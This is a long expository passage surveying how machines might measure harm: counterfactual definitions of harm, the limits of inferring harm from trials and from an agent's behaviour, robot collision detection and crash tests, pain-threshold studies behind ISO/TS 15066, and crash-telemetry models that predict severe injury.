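where $u$ is the person's utility and $d$ is the default. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts. The "min" prevents the definition from blaming someone for failing to do the impossible. Suppose the customary tip on a restaurant bill is 20 dollars, but Alice has only 5 dollars on her and leaves 1. She has harmed the waiter by 4 dollars' worth of utility and not by 19. If she had 30 dollars and left 20, she would not have harmed him, although she could have given more.

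This approach gives quite different figures for the two treatments than the first approach did. Beckers and colleagues take survival as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die after it, because it kills them before the disease can. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% of patients dead. Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, and the other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did.

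| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed by treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Patients harmed by treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues answer that medicine would normally call treatment 1 less beneficial than treatment 2 for those 16%, rather than harmful to them. Their version seems closer to what a patient means by a harmful drug. The other version is more useful for judging whether a doctor who could see each patient's traits chose badly.

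Beckers and colleagues see two problems with the obvious way to extend a measure of harm from one person to many, which is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. The first involves small probabilities. In one of their examples, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. If the penalty for death is large enough, this method favours the slower speed, but most people would rather have a driverless car that goes at the limit. The paper therefore allows a weighting function that can treat a tiny probability as zero or exaggerate it. The weighting may predict what people will accept, but it does not change the likelihood of a crash. Beckers and colleagues concede that policy-makers would have to weigh how people treat such risks against how they ought to treat them.

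Fairness is the other difficulty. A policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they were a random sample. Beckers and colleagues add a fixed penalty to the total whenever the average harm to a protected group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. Someone has to list the groups in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

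### What a trial can reveal

Both definitions assume we already have the causal model, but often we have only data. Even a perfect trial may leave the amount of harm very uncertain. Suppose 50% of people do well untreated and 60% do well with treatment. The treatment helps on average, but we can't tell from these figures how many people it made worse off.

Everyone belongs to one of four groups. Some do well either way, some do well only if treated, some do well only if untreated, and some do badly either way. The people who do well only if untreated are the ones the treatment harms. They would all do badly if treated, and only 40% of people do badly when treated, so their share cannot exceed 40%. They would also all do well untreated, which limits them to 50%, but the 40% limit is tighter. Their share can't be below 0%, and both extremes fit the data:

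| Group | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 50% | 10% |
| Does well only if treated | 10% | 50% |
| Does well only if untreated | 0% | 40% |
| Does badly either way | 40% | 0% |

In each column, the first and third rows add up to the 50% who do well untreated, and the first and second add up to the 60% who do well treated. A trial can measure only these totals, because each person is either treated or not. Enrolling a million more people would make the totals more precise but would not narrow the range. In general, if $p_0$ is the share who do well untreated and $p_1$ the share who do well treated, the share harmed lies between $\max(0,\,p_0-p_1)$ and $\min(p_0,\,1-p_1)$.

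The same limits apply to the two treatments for the imaginary disease. If we know only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either treatment, the share harmed by each treatment could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The figures of 0% and 10% came from the story about resistance and allergy.

More information about people can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the people in the first example into two equal groups. In one group, 90% do well untreated and 70% do well treated. In the other, the figures are 10% and 50%. The overall averages are still 50% untreated and 60% treated. But the treatment must harm between 20% and 30% of the first group and at most 10% of the second, or between 10% and 20% of everyone. The trial would now prove that the treatment harms some people even though it helps on average, but it wouldn't identify them.

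Assumptions can narrow the range further. If we assume that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, the share harmed is zero, but the trial cannot confirm that assumption. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a causal model should use the upper limit in place of the true harm, which ensures that it is at least as careful as intended. However, the agent would then assign the same 20% harm to treatments 1 and 2, which the definition was meant to distinguish.

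This uncertainty affects decisions in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients. Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in which Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl want to give harm more weight than benefit. In the example with 50% and 60%, the share who benefit is always 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed. A doctor who counted each harm twice would therefore treat only if the treatment harmed fewer than 10% of people, and the trial could not show whether it did.

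### What an agent's behaviour reveals

An outside observer faces a similar problem in working out what harm a machine expects to cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system chooses as if it were maximizing utility within an internal causal model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. They report a proof that, even under these assumptions, nobody can infer from the system's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be.

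For example, two medical systems could both aim to maximize survival and correctly expect 80% of patients to survive on treatment 2. One system's model includes the allergy that kills patients who would otherwise have lived. In the other system's model, all the patients who die would have died anyway. The first system therefore expects to harm 10% of patients and the second expects to harm none, but both make the same choices.

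The difference between two internal models might show only when conditions change. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI whose patients' outcomes also depend on blood pressure. They construct two internal models that agree exactly on everything observed so far. If a second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, the first model predicts good outcomes for 80% of patients under one treatment and 20% under the other. The second model predicts 40% and 80% respectively, so it favours the opposite treatment. An observer can sometimes rule out some decisions in advance, but not here. The result applies only to what can be inferred from behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues take it as a reason to design or examine a system's internal model directly.

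### Choosing the baseline and the utility

Even a complete causal model does not supply the baseline a machine needs to measure harm. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever is asking. If a patient dies after treatment 1 and the family asks whether the drug killed him, the natural baseline is no treatment, and the answer is no. If clinical guidelines required treatment 1 and the doctor gave nothing, the baseline is treatment 1, and doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.3. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the baseline is no treatment, so doing nothing causes no harm.

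Beckers and colleagues object that the formula always gives a harm of zero for the baseline action. For example, a doctor who follows the guidelines may give a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the baseline, the harm is zero, though the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline is only a point of comparison, and that choosing it doesn't imply moral approval. Anyone who wants to know what the drug did can use giving no drug as the baseline.

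Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the baseline, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody, and so would look better than one that used treatment 2. That would be a serious flaw in an agent that only minimized harm, but the agent that Richens and colleagues propose also counts utility. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 minus 0.1 times the harm aversion, and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent would withhold treatment 2 only if its harm aversion, which someone also has to choose, were above 3.

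Choosing a default utility takes just as much judgement. Beckers and colleagues say that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They give no general rule for setting the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows what people are disagreeing about. The choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery usually restores full health, with a utility of 1, but in rare cases kills the patient. Surgery does less expected harm if the default is full health, but if the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, only surgery has any expected harm.

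Richens and colleagues argue that sometimes no sensible default works. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is the amount he started with, the theft counts as harmless, because he ends up with that amount. To count the harm in full, the default would have to rise with the amount Alice stole. Their own measure can count the theft separately from the gift, but only after someone has decided to separate them.

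Whether an act counts as harm can depend on whose preferences the utility represents. Richens and colleagues use those of the person affected and assume that they are known. Beckers and colleagues usually do the same, but they allow exceptions, as when a parent refuses a child ice cream. The refusal may be a harm by the child's own utility but not by the parent's. A household robot deciding whether to hand over the ice cream would need someone to tell it which utility to use.

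## Impact tests and pain experiments

The causal models start from a known outcome, such as a patient's death or Bob's injury at the fence. A robot arm that bumps into someone has only the readings from its own joints. To infer an injury from those readings, it needs to detect the contact and have data on what that kind of contact does to a human body. The arm's existing sensors can often detect the contact. To collect the data, researchers have driven robots into crash-test dummies, deliberately damaged tissue and pressed on volunteers until they felt pain.

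### Sensing contact without skin

In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) survey methods for detecting contact using only the sensors a robot arm needs for its own movement, which they consider more practical than covering the arm in touch-sensitive skin. The arm's computer uses a model of the arm's weight and shape to predict the torque, or turning force, that each joint should need at that moment. If the arm hits somebody's shoulder, the measured torque differs from the prediction, and the computer attributes the difference to an outside force.

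The predicted torque depends on how fast the arm is accelerating. The computer usually has to estimate this from position readings by differentiating twice, which adds noise and delay. Haddadin and colleagues track the arm's momentum instead, because it depends only on position and speed. They subtract every change in momentum that the model can explain, including the effects of the motors, gravity and friction, and what remains must come from outside. This gives a number for each joint, called the residual $r$, which follows the outside torque $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ according to

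$$\frac{dr}{dt}=K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}}-r)$$

The residual is a smoothed copy of the outside torque, and the gain $K$ sets how quickly it follows changes in that torque. With a gain of 100 per second, the residual reaches 63% of the torque from a sudden, steady push after 10 milliseconds. A higher gain would make it respond faster, but sensor noise limits how high engineers can set the gain, according to DFKI's *Sensor less Collision Detection and Isolation*. The residuals also help locate the contact, because a push on one link of the arm affects only the joints between that link and the base.

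The computer reports a collision only when the residual exceeds a threshold, and Haddadin and colleagues call choosing that threshold a major practical problem. The model of the arm is never perfect, so the residual is rarely zero even when nothing is touching the arm. An unexpectedly heavy workpiece can set off an alarm if the threshold is too low, but the arm can lean on someone without triggering a response if it is too high.

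The force needed to cross a threshold also depends on the direction of the push and where it lands on the arm. Suppose the threshold at the arm's first joint is 5 newton metres. A sideways push on the first link crosses it at 10 newtons (N) if the contact is half a metre from the joint, but only at 50 N if the contact is 10 centimetres away. A push aimed at the joint's axis produces no torque there, so it never crosses the threshold.

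False alarms may also make a robot less safe, because workers might switch off a detector that keeps stopping the arm for no reason. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) write in *Kollaborierende Roboter* that tampering with safety devices has repeatedly caused accidents with conventional robots.

Detecting a contact does not establish harm, because the residual would be the same for a shoulder as for a padded chair back that gave way by the same amount. Haddadin and colleagues leave the classification of a collision as accidental or intentional, and as light or severe, to a later stage of processing because it depends on context. Torque alone is enough for some of this classification. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes an arm that a person could push back and forth along its path, and that used the estimated torque to distinguish such cooperation from a collision.

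### Crash tests on dummy heads

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built that arm, which weighs 14 kg. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (*Requirements for Safe Robots*, 2009) drove it into a standard crash-test dummy at a German automobile club's test centre, at 0.2 to 2 metres per second (m/s). They then had three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, strike a simpler mechanical head they had tuned to give the same readings as the dummy.

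Their main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the car industry uses to judge blows to the head. Engineers calculate it from the head's acceleration $a$, in multiples of gravity ($g$):

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) takes the average acceleration over a stretch of the impact, raises it to the power 2.5 and multiplies it by the duration in seconds. The HIC is the largest result for any stretch. The version DLR used considers stretches of up to 36 milliseconds. An average of 100 $g$ for 10 milliseconds gives 1,000, which crash testers associate with a 20% chance of serious injury, while an average of 20 $g$ for the same time gives only 18. Two earlier robotics studies had entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of $g$, which makes the index about 300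 times too large.

None of DLR's robots came close to a score of 1,000. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the chance of serious injury was at most about 0.15%. The heaviest robot scored 135 at 2.9 m/s (a 1.2% chance) and 246 at 3.7 m/s (a 3.6% chance).

Haddadin and colleagues were surprised that the HIC levelled off as robots got heavier. They explain it by treating the head and the robot as two masses with a spring between them. If they meet at speed $v$, the greatest force is

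$$F_{\max}=v\sqrt{\mu k},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_H\,m_R}{m_H+m_R}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the contact, $m_H$ is the mass of the head and $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass that resists the head in the direction of the blow. As $m_R$ grows, $\mu$ approaches the mass of the head, and the force approaches a ceiling. An effective mass of about 17 kg already produces 90% of the greatest possible force. When an enormous robot hits someone's head at 2 m/s, the effect is much the same as when the person walks quickly into a wall.

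The scores were low partly because the HIC is meant to separate life-threatening head injuries from others, and car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s. The index depends on how sharply the head accelerates, but a facial bone breaks when the force on it is too great. Haddadin and colleagues put the breaking force of the upper jaw at 660 N and its stiffness at about 100 N per millimetre. For a head of about 4 kg, the formula predicts that a very heavy robot would reach that force at roughly 1 m/s. In their own simulations, which used deliberately pessimistic stiffness values, heavy robots could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 m/s. A robot that relied only on the HIC would therefore rate a broken jaw as very minor.

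The tests also showed that a contact detector can do little about a fast, hard blow, and that a soft covering works better. At 2 m/s, the force on the dummy's head rose and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the torque in the arm's joints peaked only afterwards. Even when the researchers triggered the arm's reaction from an accelerometer at the point of impact, about as early as possible, the injury scores did not change, because the motors could not take energy out of the arm quickly enough.

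A late signal could still prompt the robot to stop and call for help, but it would be a poor measure of how badly the person was hurt. In impacts at 1 m/s and above, the joint torques exceeded their specified maximum for several milliseconds. A mechanical stop limits the torque sensor's range, so hard blows of different strengths can produce the same reading.

The lightweight arm then struck a volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and 1.5 m/s on the head. The researchers observed no injury, which agrees with the dummy tests, though one volunteer is weak evidence about other people.

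### When the head cannot move away

A robot's mass matters much more if the person is trapped against a wall or table. Haddadin and colleagues simulated the force on a clamped upper jaw when each robot hits it at 2 m/s and brakes as hard as it can. The table lists these forces. It also lists the force that the spring formula gives for a free 4 kg head, as a share of the force from an infinitely heavy robot.

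| Robot's total mass | Effective mass | Free head: share of greatest possible force | Clamped upper jaw: simulated force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | about 4 kg | 71% | 1,200 N |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 87% | 2,200 N |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 97% | 5,100 N |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 99.9% | 23,600 N |

All four forces on the clamped jaw exceed the 660 N that would break it. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, an earlier paper by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, gives a chest compression of 14 millimetres for the lightweight arm and more than 220 millimetres for the heaviest robot. The larger compression corresponds to a fatal injury.

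Even the lightweight arm is dangerous when it is nearly straight. As the elbow straightens, the same joint torque produces a larger force along the arm. The hand moves slowly at this point, so the head hardly accelerates and the HIC does not measure the danger. In a simplified calculation, a rigid arm without contact detection would break a clamped upper jaw anywhere in the last 27 centimetres before full extension. With a detection threshold of 10% of the maximum joint torque, this distance shrank to about 2 centimetres.

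A more detailed simulation used a detection threshold of 2%, the lowest the researchers could achieve at the time. The arm reversed before the force reached the jaw's breaking point, even with the person standing 16 millimetres from the arm's fully extended position. Detection can prevent an injury in this case because the force builds slowly enough for the arm to react.

### A map from impact to injury

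Data on the forces that break bones don't cover cuts and bruises, and injuries also depend on whether a robot hits someone with a rounded elbow or the corner of a gripper. In *A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause*, Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2012) set out to relate an impact's mass, speed and shape to the injury it produces, described in medical terms. Their evidence included drop tests, in which researchers drop an impactor of known mass and shape onto tissue and grade the damage medically. Repeating the test with different masses, speeds and shapes shows which combinations cause which injuries.

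A program called a motion supervisor uses the map to limit the robot's speed. It calculates the highest speed at which an injury would stay within an acceptable grade, based on the effective mass, speed and shape at each point on the robot that might strike someone. The same arm might be allowed to swing quickly when a smooth, padded surface leads but have to slow down when a narrow tool does.

The journal version of this work is titled *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (2012), though "represent" would be more accurate than "understand". The map represents injury, and the supervisor uses it to limit the robot's speed in advance, but does not check after a collision whether the predicted injury occurred. A person has to decide which grade of injury is acceptable. Bench tests on tissue also can't detect pain, or swelling that appears the next day.

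The group later worked with medical centres to build a database of injuries and wrote planning programs that take injury data into account, according to *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, a web page of the Technical University of Munich. The researchers also developed a "safety map" that combines impact data with the properties of a particular robot.

### Pain thresholds

Safety standards aim to prevent injuries much milder than a broken bone. In 2006, ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allowed people to work alongside a robot if its speed was at most 0.25 m/s, its power at most 80 W or its static force at most 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues argued in their crash-test paper that these limits had no biomechanical basis and were needlessly strict.

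ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, introduced separate limits for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and does not allow such contact to stress the body beyond the onset of pain or cause even slight injuries.

Some of the limits come from an experiment that Muttray and colleagues ran in Mainz for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. They tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers. A machine pressed a small probe against the skin with steadily increasing force until the volunteer felt pain, and a film on the probe recorded the pressure. Vacuum mattresses held the body still, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*. The researchers measured each person at the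 29 sites in three rounds.

| Site | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Pad of the index finger, non-dominant hand | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

The finger pad could take about four times as much force as the jaw muscle, and at each site the least sensitive tenth of people tolerated about three times as much as the most sensitive tenth. Most of the variation was between individuals. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference across the ages tested. A robot may not detect forces this small. In the earlier example, a push of up to 50 N on the first link close to the joint would go unnoticed, and 50 N is more than three times the median threshold at the jaw muscle.

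This experiment has better ground truth than most of the work on harm because the volunteers said when it hurt. It also tests whether pain comes before injury. In 12,047 measurements, Muttray and colleagues found 16 minor bruises, on the pelvis, thigh or calf of 10 people. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for squeezing healthy people, but that the result does not readily apply to people who are ill. However, even a minor bruise is an injury, and the standard does not permit any injuries.

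ISO/TS 15066 set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the Mainz values, so about three-quarters of the measured thresholds were at or below the limit. A squeeze exactly at the limit would therefore hurt most people like the volunteers. A robot that keeps to the limits has probably not injured a healthy adult, but it can't infer that the contact was painless. In DGUV's view, risk assessments should treat such strains "not as injuries, but as unpleasant strain events".

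The Mainz study also covered only squeezing, which differs from striking. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* traces the specification's limits for impacts to literature surveys. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, describes most of the first edition's limits as provisional. By then, the institute had completed three volunteer studies to refine them.

In one study, researchers struck volunteers with a pendulum fitted with impactors of different shapes, raising the energy until each person felt slight pain. They estimated limits for untested body parts, and according to DGUV, published data suggest that these estimates are conservative enough. Together with an earlier study, the study gave limits for 21 body parts.

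The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adopted the approach of ISO/TS 15066, so the main standard now includes limits on contact force and pressure.

### A speed limit for striking a hand

ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit using the same spring formula that DLR used for the head, solved for speed:

$$v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The specification treats a hand as a mass of 0.6 kg on a spring with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre, and allows a force of 280 N in a brief impact. Suppose the robot's effective mass is 10 kg. The combined mass is then

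$$\mu=\frac{0.6\times 10}{0.6+10}\approx 0.566\ \text{kg}$$

and the speed limit is

$$v=\frac{280}{\sqrt{0.566\times 75{,}000}}\approx 1.4\ \text{m/s}$$

which is about walking pace. A robot a hundred times heavier would have a limit of 1.3 m/s, because the hand's small mass accounts for nearly all of $\mu$.

The speed limit changes far more if the hand is lying on a table. The hand can't move away, so the spring has to absorb all the energy of the robot's 10 kg, and the same formula gives about 0.3 m/s. The specification also sets a lower force limit for clamping than for brief impacts, which would reduce the speed limit further.

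The calculation covers only force, but a robot also has to respect the pressure limits, so a narrow edge may need a lower speed than a broad pad. Someone must decide in advance which part of the body the robot is likely to hit. The same movement might reach a tall worker's abdomen and a shorter worker's chest.

### Humanoid robots

A robot arm bolted to the floor can respond to a contact by stopping, but a humanoid robot must also stay upright. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017) point out in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* that a humanoid's reaction therefore depends on very accurate information about the contact. If it froze in mid-stride, it might fall on the person it had just touched. Anything that falls freely for one metre lands at about 4.4 m/s, more than twice the speed at which DLR found a heavy robot very unlikely to threaten someone's life.

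Walking makes detection harder, since every footstep is a contact that the robot has to tell apart from a collision. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) applies the momentum method to legged robots. The method detects whether something touched the robot, but predicting the injury from a humanoid's punch or fall would require impact data for the speeds and masses involved.

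### People and objects the tests left out

Most of these results are for healthy adults. Haddadin and colleagues warn that their bone data, which come from cadavers, do not apply to children or elderly people. The Mainz volunteers were all at least 18. A later trial, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, accepted only people aged 19 to 59 and excluded those with conditions that might have affected the results, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma. These exclusions are sensible in a trial that inflicts pain, but they leave out many of the people a care robot would work with. Diabetes, for instance, can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, so that a person feels no pain from a squeeze that injures them.

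To extend the limits to children, engineers would need a force limit and stiffness for a child's hand, as well as its smaller mass. Halving only the mass of the hand in the formula, to 0.3 kg, raises the permitted speed from 1.4 to 1.9 m/s, because a lighter hand is easier to push aside.

Sharp tools need different measures. In the earlier DLR paper, Haddadin and colleagues cite tests in which a knife pierced bare skin at an average of 76.5 N, and three layers of typical clothing at 173.2 N. Both forces are well below the 280 N that the specification allows in a brief blow to the hand, so a robot holding a knife could stab someone while its force readings stayed within that limit.

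The effects of repeated contact are also uncertain. In the Mainz experiment, bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements onwards, which suggests that individually harmless loads may cause injury when repeated. Three rounds are not much like the experience of a worker whom a robot bumps many times a day for years.

Even for a healthy adult and a blunt robot, the data give only a probability of pain. Suppose a robot arm estimates that it has squeezed someone with 30 N. Fewer than one in ten of the Mainz volunteers would have felt pain at that force on the pad of a finger, but more than nine in ten would have on the jaw muscle. The torque in the arm's joints could be the same in both cases, so the robot would need a camera or some other source of information to identify the body part. It could then estimate the probability of pain for people like the volunteers. To find out whether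 this person was in pain, it would have to ask, and detecting an injury the person could not feel would still require a medical examination.

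## Estimating unseen injuries from crash records and remote sensors

Medical examinations miss injuries too, especially in the first minutes after an accident. Someone with a concussion may walk and talk normally. Bleeding inside the abdomen is not visible from outside, and a healthy young patient's pulse and blood pressure can look normal for some time. A neck injury may not hurt until the next morning. Doctors call a serious injury occult if it has no outward sign when they first examine the patient.

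A machine that never touches the casualty may have evidence that an examiner lacks, though it seems even worse placed to find an unseen injury. A crashed car has a record of how suddenly it stopped, and a drone can reach a casualty before any medic does.

### How often people miss injuries

*Evaluation of Inpatient Surveillance After High-Energy Accident Without Apparent Serious Injury* covers 363 patients, many of them from car and motorcycle crashes. Fourteen, or just under 4%, had an injury that doctors had missed. Most of these were broken bones or torn ligaments that could wait for outpatient treatment. However, an 18-year-old man who had been in a car crash needed emergency surgery because an injured small intestine was bleeding into his abdomen. A 60-year-old motorcyclist had two broken ribs and air trapped around a lung. Doctors recommended a chest tube, but he left the hospital against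 their advice.

The number of missed injuries researchers find depends on how they look for them. For *A Prospective Evaluation of Missed Injuries in Trauma Patients*, a nurse telephoned patients one month and six months after they went home, and an emergency physician reviewed the records of anyone who reported a missed injury. This count left out patients who didn't answer the phone or didn't suspect an injury. *The role of autopsy on the diagnosis of missed injuries* compared hospital charts with autopsy reports from São Paulo, so it included only patients who had died.

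Most research on ambulances and crashes counts a patient as severely injured if their Injury Severity Score (ISS) is 16 or more. To calculate the score, doctors grade each injury from 1 to 6, take the worst grade from each of the three most badly hurt body regions, and add up the squares. A single grade 4 injury therefore gives a score of 16. A concussion on its own normally scores far less, so even a perfect predictor of severe injury by this definition would miss most concussions, however long the symptoms lasted.

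Ambulance crews have less time and fewer instruments than a hospital. In the Utrecht region of the Netherlands, 920 of 29,737 patients had severe injuries, and the undertriage rate was 29.6%, according to *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*. Undertriage generally means taking a severely injured patient to a hospital that is not a major trauma centre, so the rate corresponds to roughly 270 people. Some crews may have recognised the injury but chosen a nearer hospital, so the rate is only a rough guide to how many injuries they missed.

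Early signs of severe injury are harder to interpret in older patients. *Accuracy of a Prehospital Triage Protocol in Predicting In-Hospital Mortality* tested a protocol that sorts patients into three grades of severity before they reach hospital. In the mildest grade, 40% of patients aged 65 and over had severe injuries, compared with 26% of younger patients. Both shares are high partly because 43% of all patients in the study had severe injuries.

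Emergency dispatchers can't see the casualty. *A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm* describes up to ten questions that a dispatcher could ask a caller at a crash, such as whether anyone is trapped or over 75, to decide whether to send an ambulance with lights and sirens. The algorithm had an undertriage rate of 2.7%, but an overtriage rate of 84.8%. An earlier review of dispatch systems found undertriage rates from 1.1% to 68%.

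### A probability from the car's own sensors

After a bad crash, many cars automatically call a service centre, send their location and open a voice line. Advanced systems also estimate whether anyone in the car is severely injured. Advisors at OnStar, the in-car communications service of General Motors, pass this estimate to the local emergency centre, which may change the response it sends, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The call helps most when the occupants are unconscious and nobody else has noticed the crash. In a German study, *Prospective observation and merging of motor vehicle accident data*, 10% of the vehicles had a privately run system of this kind.

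Enriquez and Lee, in *Predicting Severe Injury in Motor Vehicle Crashes*, set out one such model in full. They work for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and used its records of 13,146 crashed vehicles in which investigators had documented both the crash and the injuries. After weighting the records to represent the whole country, they found a severe injury in 2% of vehicles. Their model gives the probability $p$ that a vehicle contains someone with an ISS of 16 or more:

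$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=-14.47+3.51\,\ln(\Delta v)+d+b+c+m$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the vehicle's change of speed in the crash, in miles per hour. The term $d$ depends on the direction of the force and adds 2.68 for a blow from the left, 1.78 from the right, 1.06 from the front and nothing from the rear. The term $b$ is −1.43 if everyone wore a seat belt and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are smaller. The term $c$ lowers the result for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, and $m$ adds 0.54 if the vehicle had more than one significant impact.

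Change of speed matters most. Doubling it multiplies the odds of a severe injury by about 11. Direction and seat belts also make a large difference, as the formula's results for an ordinary car with a single impact and a change of speed of 30 mph show:

| Direction of the blow | Seat belts | Probability of severe injury |
|---|---|---|
| Rear | everyone belted | 2% |
| Front | everyone belted | 5% |
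| Right | everyone belted | 10% |
| Front | someone unbelted | 18% |
| Left | everyone belted | 22% |

A panel of experts convened by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended alerting rescuers when the probability reaches 20%. Only the last of these five crashes would qualify. A frontal crash with everyone belted would qualify only if the change of speed reached about 46 mph.

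These percentages describe a class of crashes. If the model is right, about 5 in every 100 cars with the second combination in the table contain someone with a severe injury, but the model gives all 100 the same percentage, so it cannot show which ones. The result is the same whether the driver is 25 or 85, because age is not an input.

### Choosing the cut-off

With a cut-off of 20%, Enriquez and Lee's model had a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 26%, which means it missed nearly three-quarters of the vehicles with a severe injury. It also missed 59% of the vehicles in which someone was fatally injured. An earlier model, which Kononen and colleagues developed for OnStar in 2011, did somewhat better with the same cut-off, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%.

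The low sensitivity is mostly due to the cut-off. Given a random vehicle with a severe injury and a random one without, Enriquez and Lee's model assigns the first a higher probability 84% of the time. But severe injuries are so rare that the model gives half of all vehicles a probability below 0.6%, and few of either kind reach 20%. The American College of Surgeons recommends missing no more than 5% of severely injured patients, and accepts overtriage of 25 to 35%.

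Enriquez and Lee weighed the value of the lives saved against the cost of sending people with minor injuries to trauma centres. In a preliminary calculation, they arrived at a cut-off of about 0.8%, which raised the sensitivity to 91% but cut the specificity to 60%. Under the formula, a frontal crash with everyone belted would trigger an alert at a change of speed of about 17 mph. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, would fall from about 42% at the higher cut-off to about 4%.

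Telemetry may still predict injury severity as well as the rules that ambulance crews follow. *Crash Telemetry-Based Injury Severity Prediction is Equivalent to or Out-Performs Field Protocols* (2019) found that it did as well or better, using the same national crash records and excluding rollovers. Enriquez and Lee also had to exclude rollovers, and they note that investigators' estimates of a crash may differ from what the car's own recorder would have measured.

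### A field test in Michigan

*Field Assessment of GM/OnStar Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, by Owen of GM and Wang and Zhang of the University of Michigan, avoids that last problem by testing on real emergency calls. It matched telemetry from Michigan crashes between 2014 and 2021 with police reports and, where possible, hospital records. The newer OnStar models it tested make a separate prediction for each seat. Their target was an ISS of 15 or more, which is the same as 16 or more because the score is a sum of three squares and no three squares add up to 15.

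| Drivers with hospital records | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| No severe injury | 57 | 477 | 534 |

The sensitivity was 67% and the specificity 89%, and about one alert in ten was correct. The sensitivity is very uncertain because there were only nine severe injuries, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%.

Owen and colleagues examined the cases that the model missed. A 60-year-old driver apparently had a medical emergency before crashing and had other illnesses that made the outcome worse. The driver's ISS was 29, but the model had put the probability of severe injury at 0.4%. An object fell through the windshield onto a 42-year-old driver in a crash that the model rated at 0.5%. An 86-year-old who also seems to have fallen ill at the wheel died after a crash rated at 19.4%, just under the cut-off. The telemetry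 could have been perfectly accurate in all three cases, because something other than the violence of the crash caused the injury.

For another 965 vehicles, the researchers had only police officers' injury ratings from the scene, which can differ greatly from a doctor's. The police rated 11 of these drivers as dead or seriously injured, and the model produced an alert for five. Four of the six it missed did not leave by ambulance. They may have been badly hurt and found their own way to a hospital, or the officer may have been wrong. Owen and colleagues kept these vehicles despite the less reliable injury data, because dropping them would have removed most of the crashes in which the system has to work.

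With both groups and the front passengers included, the models identified 14 of 24 severe injuries and raised about 100 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off from 20% to 5% would have identified five more people but increased false alarms to 379. Owen and colleagues warn that ambulance services may not have the capacity to respond to so many.

GM's previous model made a single prediction for the whole vehicle. OnStar's advisors could improve that prediction by asking over the voice line whether the car held any women or anyone over 55, and then recalculating. This is an easy way to get information that the sensors lack, but an unconscious driver can't answer.

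### When the casualty is outside the car

A car's change of speed is almost no guide to what happened to a pedestrian it hit. If a 1,500 kg car strikes a 75 kg person at 30 mph and the two move on together, the car slows by only about 1.4 mph, while the person's speed changes by almost 29 mph. Enriquez and Lee assumed that a car would call for help if its airbags went off or its speed changed by at least 15 mph. This car's change of speed would be too small to trigger a call.

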